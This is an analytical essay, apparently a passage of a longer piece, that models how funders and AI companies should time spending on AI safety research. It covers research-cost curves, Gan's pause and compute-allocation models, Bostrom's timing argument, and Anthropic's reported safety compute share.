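With α at 0.5, a funder who spends just over 93% of the budget in the first period brings the stock to 2.2 by the early date and is ready for both dates. With constant costs, spending the whole budget at once brings the stock only to 2.0, so the funder can be ready only for the late date. The cheapest way to do that is to spend 36% of the budget in each period, leaving 28% unspent. With α at −0.5, no schedule reaches 2.2, and the best one reaches 2.14.

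Falling costs now strongly favour early spending, because they make it feasible to prepare for the early date, and doing so also prepares the funder for the late one. Rising costs affect the timing only by removing the reason to spend on research at all. Similarly, the firm in Grossman and Shapiro's model would never start a project whose cost was sure to exceed the prize.

A funder is unlikely to know the required amount so exactly. The success curve can be read as describing that uncertainty, with its height at any stock giving the chance that this much research is enough. Grossman and Shapiro also studied a firm that doesn't know how much progress it needs, and found that its spending should rise and fall with the project's current value. If each further unit of progress is always equally likely to be the last one needed, the project's prospects never change, and the firm should spend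 at a constant rate. If the prospects get worse as the firm continues without success, it may have to cut its spending or give up.

Their result gives another reason to spend early when costs rise. If every unit of research in a field has the same chance of solving the problem, the firm's prospects stay the same under constant costs. Under rising costs, each unit takes more effort than the last, so a given amount of effort becomes less likely to succeed, and the firm should spend most at the start. Under falling costs, its prospects improve and its spending should grow. This argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, but it assumes that the firm finds out as soon as it has succeeded. A safety funder may get no such signal before AGI arrives.

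### One curve on which both favour haste

In the examples so far, rising costs favour early spending in some cases and falling costs in others. Cook and Corlouer found both with a single S-shaped curve. The two-period example can produce the same pattern if the chance of success is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−3·(R − S₀)))

where S₀ is again the level that gives an even chance, here measured in research alone. The table gives the best share of the budget to spend in the first period.

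| Research needed for an even chance | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93% | 90% | 87% |
| 2.5 | 74% | 67% | 69% |
| 3.5 | 52% | 57% | 63% |

In the middle row, the funder should spend earlier than under constant costs whether costs rise or fall.

Falling costs have this effect because they let the stock of research grow past the steepest part of the curve. By the late date the stock reaches 2.84, well past the halfway point of 2.5, and further research has started to matter less. With constant costs it reaches only 2.39, where the curve is still getting steeper. A funder with falling costs therefore gains less by saving for the late date and can do more for the early one.

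Rising costs favour earlier spending mainly because research costs less at the early date. The stock of research is 1.71 then and 2.12 at the late date, so the same effort produces about 11% more research early on. This outweighs the effect of the curve, which still favours the late date by about as much as it does under constant costs.

When the problem is easier, as in the top row, falling costs favour earlier spending and rising costs favour later spending. The funder is well past the halfway point by the late date in every case, but rising costs leave it less far ahead, so the second period's research matters more than it does under falling costs. The order reverses in the bottom row, where the problem is harder and the funder stays on the lower part of the curve. Each unit of research there adds more than the one before. Falling costs let the funder build up a much larger stock by the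 late date, which is a reason to wait. Rising costs make the stocks at the two dates more alike, so the funder has less reason to favour the late one.

For a funder in the middle row, getting the timing slightly wrong barely reduces the chance of success. If α is 0.5 and the funder spends 67% in the first period instead of 74%, its average chance falls by about 0.3 percentage points. The value of α matters much more. With the best schedule in each case, the average chance is 47% when α is 0.5, 27% when it is zero and 16% when it is −0.5. So a funder might learn a good deal about its prospects by measuring α and still have little reason to change its schedule.

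### Whether this explains the published result

The middle row reproduces Cook and Corlouer's pattern, but that doesn't prove that their result has the same cause. Their model combines all the effects described above, some of which oppose each other. When the date is known, depreciation makes rising costs a reason to spend later, but uncertainty about the date can make them a reason to spend earlier. The success curve can strengthen or reverse either effect.

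Changing α also changes today's stock of research, because the model works it out from past spending with the same growth equation. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders had spent $198 million on research since 2005, with spending growing by 25% a year. If the stock was zero in 2005 and spending grew smoothly, their equation gives very different stocks by 2022:

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0 | α = −0.5 |
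|---|---|---|---|
| Research stock in 2022 | About 200 units | 26 units | 11 units |
| Research added by a budget of $45 million a year, before depreciation | About 45 units | 3 units | 1 unit |

In the model, the user sets today's chance of success and the steepness of the curve directly. Changing α therefore doesn't affect today's chance of success, but it greatly changes how quickly the funder can raise it. With α at 0.5, the funder can get through the steep part of the curve quickly, much as if the problem were easy, while with α at −0.5 it makes slow progress, as if the problem were hard. For AGI dates around 2040, Cook and Corlouer found that harder problems called for slower spending, so this effect alone would make their result for rising costs more puzzling.

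Influence over AI developers might explain the early spending. A funder that finds research expensive could put more of its money into influence, which competition makes more expensive over time in Cook and Corlouer's model. That would be a reason to spend quickly even though research itself offers none. Cook and Corlouer saw something similar when they made research and influence very poor substitutes. The funder started with much less influence than research and had to spend at a high rate to catch up. Whether this also happens when α is −0.5 would depend on how the total divides between research and influence, and they don't give figures for that case.

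Anyone with the paper's notebook could check this. Setting the weight on research to 1 removes influence from the model, and setting depreciation to zero removes another of the effects. The appendix describes a similar research-only version, but without the R^α term. Someone would need to add that term back, start all three fields with the same stock and pace of research, and see whether the best schedule still speeds up when α is negative. If it does, the cause must be the uncertain date and the success curve. If it doesn't, the next step would be to restore influence and the original starting stocks one at a time.

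## Whether to wait until AI makes safety research easier

Toby Ord gave funders a reason to wait in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. He imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the largest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that policy work would have done more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help.

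He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He was guessing, and at the time he expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. In the meantime, he wanted people to do work that keeps its value whichever problem turns out to matter, such as recruiting, raising money and deciding which risks to tackle. Such work might be worth ten times as much if done early. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or draws academics into the field.

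Ord meant this advice for the decade ending in 2024 and expected specific research to take a larger share of the effort after that. Even by his timeline, nearsightedness is now a weaker reason to wait than it was when he wrote.

### Who lowers the cost

Ord also mentioned that later researchers might have better tools. How far this supports waiting depends on who builds them. If safety researchers have to build the tools themselves, the saving is part of α, the effect of the field's own results on its costs. In that case, a field that stops work for five years faces the same costs when it resumes, or higher ones if some of its results have gone out of date. But if AI companies build the tools for their own reasons, research gets cheaper even if the funder spends nothing.

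The equation for research, again without depreciation, needs one more term to separate the two:

dR/dt = B · x^η · R^α

B is the productivity that safety research gets from outside progress, and it grows at a rate b whatever the funder does. Suppose the funder knows when AGI will arrive. With depreciation restored, its spending should then grow at

g = (r + b + (1−α)·δ) / (1−η)

Outside progress works like a higher interest rate, because money spent later buys more research. The table uses the earlier inputs of $4 billion, 8.5% interest, 3% depreciation, constant costs within the field (α = 0) and η = 0.3.

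| | Initial spending if B is constant | Initial spending if B grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI in 18 years | $100 million a year | $17 million a year |
| AGI in 8 years | $358 million a year | $181 million a year |

Outside progress of 10% a year cuts the best initial budget by more than four fifths if 18 years are left, and by about half if eight years are left.

The two sources of falling cost also depend on each other. AI agents can already improve a model's score on well-defined safety tests, but people had to write the tests. If a funder waits for better agents without paying for tests, the agents may have little to work on.

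### The chance that AGI arrives first

A funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive has to weigh cheaper research against the chance of being too late. With 8.5% interest and outside progress of 10% a year, a dollar held for a year buys 19% more research. If we ignore diminishing returns and assume that research is equally useful whenever AGI arrives, waiting that year is better only if the chance of AGI arriving during it is below 16%. If B grows by 50% a year, the limit rises to 39%. If later research is ten times as valuable, as Ord guessed, waiting is better unless the chance of AGI arriving first is above 90%.

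A toy model shows how strongly the expected date of AGI can affect spending on safety research. In the model, donors act as one and decide once a decade how much to spend on this research and how much to invest. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they haven't funded enough by the time it arrives, everyone dies. If they have, they can spend any remaining money on other good things.

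| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% of capital a year for the first decade, then 1% to 2% |
| Around 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Shorter timelines lead to faster spending in the toy model, as they do in Cook and Corlouer's model, but the rates are much lower than most of theirs. One likely reason is that leftover money has value in the toy model but not in theirs. In an earlier version of the toy model, leftover money had no value, and the donors spent a much larger share of their capital each decade. The toy model also keeps the price of research fixed, so it includes the danger of waiting for better tools but not the benefit.

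A variant with people instead of money supports Ord's advice in an extreme form. Suppose the field has 1% of the people it needs, and recruiting increases the workforce by 20% a year. If the median date of AGI is 2050, the best plan is for everyone to recruit until then and start research afterwards. But there is an even chance that AGI arrives before 2050, in which case the field would have done no research.

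The break-even figures above treat outside progress and the arrival of AGI as separate, although both may come from the same advances in AI. If AI becomes good at safety research only shortly before it becomes dangerous, research may be cheap for only a few months. How much a funder or developer could achieve in that time depends on how quickly the danger rises.

### Learning while the danger grows

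The economist Li Gan's three preprints from late 2026 model such a period, the 18 months that a company at full speed needs to reach AI better than top experts at almost everything. Gan writes the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe might happen, as

λ = (h + k · dF/dt) · e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model. The term h is the danger of having a model of that capability in use, which adds up for as long as the model is in use, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model. S is safety knowledge, measured by the protection it gives, so adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves all later danger.

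Safety knowledge grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F) · y(s)

where s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and y describes how learning depends on that share. The yield σ plays the same part as B, because it can rise as AI gets more capable, regardless of how much safety research anyone has done.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no computing set aside for safety, since a company also learns from watching the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. In Gan's example, quadrupling the safety share doubles the second half and leaves the first unchanged, so learning is 1.5 times as fast. That corresponds to an η of about 0.29, almost the same as Cook's guess of 0.3. Both numbers are assumptions, so their agreement is not evidence for either.

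The main scenario takes its risks from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the period has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut this risk to 40%. The results below follow from these judgments and are not estimates of the real risk. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of only 5% to 10%.

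Pausing the development of stronger models gives safety research more time, but the existing model remains dangerous in the meantime. For a short pause, after which the company resumes its old path, Gan gives the danger saved per month as

v = m·A − w

Here m is the knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of standing still. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is about 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the hazard ahead by 0.117, or about 8%. By month 16, the existing model is so dangerous, and so little of the path remains, that a pause at the usual safety share does more harm than good.

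### When waiting pays

This makes an early pause look better, but stronger models might make safety research more productive, and knowledge about early models may be less useful for later ones. According to Gan, a later pause of the same length is preferable exactly when the extra protection it provides after the later date outweighs the protection given up between the two dates and any increase in danger during the pause itself.

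The table shows results for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability-research computing to safety. The second column gives the share of knowledge from the start of the period that is still useful at the end. Without a pause, the risk is 75% in every row.

| Yield of safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
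|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only in the last row, where stronger models make research more productive and knowledge gained early would have faded. Even there, it lowers the risk by only about three percentage points.

Tripling the yield doesn't by itself justify any delay, because a year's pause at the start already removes about 89% of the later danger if the knowledge lasts. A more productive pause later could reduce only the remaining 11%, and it would come too late to reduce the danger that came before it. If half the knowledge fades, an early pause removes only about two thirds of the danger at the end of the period, which leaves more for later research to remove.

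This result depends on how productive safety research is initially. If a year of early work achieved very little, there would be more to gain from a later pause with much better tools. A threefold increase may also be too small for a period in which AI learns to do nearly all intellectual work.

A cap on the monthly hazard can also change the best date to start a pause. For the last row of the table, Gan considers a cap of 0.15. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy it. Earlier pauses produce too little lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and later ones start after the company has already exceeded the cap. If the cap is about a third as high, no start date satisfies it.

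### Safety computing paid for by customers

A company can also do more safety research without pausing, by taking computing power from its customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan caps customers' losses at 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Capability research keeps half of all computing power and continues at full speed.

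If the company holds the safety share constant, this budget raises that share from 5% to 14.8% of all computing and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If the company does more of the safety work early, the same budget cuts the risk to 51%. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing going to safety and returns to 5% once capability is halfway to its final level. In a version where the risk starts at 25%, the early schedule cuts it to 14%.

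Early safety work protects the company for longer. Customers also lose less from it, because it takes computing from them while models are weak and computing is scarce. Rising productivity can reverse this advantage for customers, but only if safety research becomes more than 3.16 times as productive over the whole period and its productivity is growing by more than 5.5% a month at the time. Even then, waiting might not be worthwhile, because the company would lose protection in the meantime.

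One assumption behind these thresholds favours early work: in the main version, a given share of computing produces the same amount of safety knowledge each month, even though total computing doubles every six months. A company with eight times as many chips therefore learns no faster from a 5% share. If safety research benefits from the extra chips, waiting becomes more attractive. Gan finds that when the part of learning that uses computing grows with the square root of total computing, growth in computing no longer favours early work, though the other reasons for starting early remain.

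### What a delay costs people now alive

The harms of delay considered so far are lost money, lost services and exposure to dangerous AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds the deaths that occur during the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and AI far more capable than people might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares launching such AI to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

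In his simplest example, people have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds. If the only options are launching now and never launching, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

When safety research can lower that chance, a delay may be worthwhile. These are some of his best delays:

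| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The falls are relative, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% to 18%. Roughly, people should wait as long as another year lowers the chance of disaster by more than their own chance of dying that year, which is about 2.5% in the example. Waiting achieves too little if safety research progresses slowly, and if it progresses very fast, people soon have most of the benefit.

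Bostrom suggests that for many inputs the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Gan favours an earlier pause in the main scenario. Gan minimises the risk of catastrophe subject to limits on other losses, while Bostrom maximises the expected lives of people who already exist. Bostrom's approach excludes future generations, whose interests could justify a much longer wait.

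By Bostrom's calculation, slowing AI development would lead to deaths, though it could also give safety researchers more time to use better tools. A foundation can postpone its grants without causing those deaths, because doing so doesn't postpone AGI.

### Slowing AI to give safety research time

Several heads of AI companies called for such a slowdown in September 2026. Ghaffary reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI also urged a slower pace, but he and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could manage it themselves. President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

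Amodei's argument relies on outside progress. According to Gan, he thinks safety researchers can get much more done with today's models than they could a few years ago, and that slower development could give them another year or two. If he is right, a funder who has been waiting for better tools would have the tools and more time to use them.

In Gan's scenario, AI developed at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and only three to cover the second. To bring the final model under a monthly hazard limit of about 0.05, the company needs 4.05 units of safety knowledge, enough to cut the danger 57-fold. By month 15, it has about 1.3 units. Even if the model it has by then tripled the yield of safety research and the company put all its computing into safety, the remaining research would take almost four months, longer than the three left at full speed.

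Gan also calculates what a year's delay could achieve. The company puts all its computing into safety for 12 months, then repeats its original development path a year late. Because its computing has grown fourfold, it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The risk falls from 75% to 2% if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and is 8% if it is 69% as productive. Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months.

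A gentler plan starts with 7.5 months of safety research, then allocates about 39% of computing to customers while development continues. Customers lose 4.1% of five years' services, and the remaining risk is 8%, provided that safety research is as productive as assumed. If it is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no schedule can meet both the hazard limit and a one-year limit on delay.

Delay without useful safety research can increase the risk. If the company cuts capability research to 7.7% of its computing and its safety research achieves nothing, the risk rises by about five percentage points, because dangerous models are in use for longer. Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, so it is hard to say how much a slowdown would improve safety.

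A slowdown also has to include competitors. In Gan's model of three competing companies, the period lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed or reserve computing for safety research.

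### Present spending

Comparing a foundation with Cook and Corlouer's model requires knowing its yearly spending on AI risk and the capital it has set aside for it. Their estimate that spending is at most 3% of capital a year dates from 2022. A larger budget today wouldn't necessarily mean a higher rate, since the capital may have grown too.

This comparison doesn't apply to government spending, because a government institute usually has to spend its budget within the year and can't invest the money and wait for research to become cheaper. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the institute's work would belong in the term they suggested for outside research. If the government pays for much of the field, a foundation has more reason to fund what the government leaves out.

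AI companies divide up a flow of computing power, so their figures are closer to Gan's safety share. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures for tracking AI development, one of which is how computing is allocated. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

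This may be an underestimate, because Anthropic counted work as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. The 12% reported for AI-driven research is less certain, because EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, not as safety's share of AI-driven research.

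Gan's 5% is a share of all computing, including what serves customers, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%. Safety and capability research together take 55% of computing in Gan's scenario, so safety gets about 9% of research computing. With the constant safety share of 14.8%, safety would get 23% of research computing, nearly four times Anthropic's figure.

The dollar amounts may still be large. Gan cites figures from the registration statement for Anthropic's public share offering. The company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. At least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to something other than serving paying customers. If 73% went to research and 6% of that to safety, the safety computing cost about $240 million in the quarter, excluding salaries, which is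 three times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI risk in all of 2021. The estimate is rough because the 73% includes free users and internal use, and one week in July may not be typical.

Promises to spend more on safety also need care, because a fixed amount becomes a smaller share as a company grows. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. If a company's computing doubles every six months, 20% of its present stock equals 5% of its stock after one year and 0.3% after three. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A share of each year's budget grows with the company, but this one would also cover salaries and work on ethical use.

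Gan also considers which part of a company's work should give up the computing. In the main version, capability research should give it up if it uses more than 64% of the total, because taking a little away from it then causes less delay. Anthropic's 73% is above that level, though its true research share could be below it once free users and internal use are excluded. If the computing comes from capability research, stronger models arrive later, so safety researchers get more time as well as more computing.
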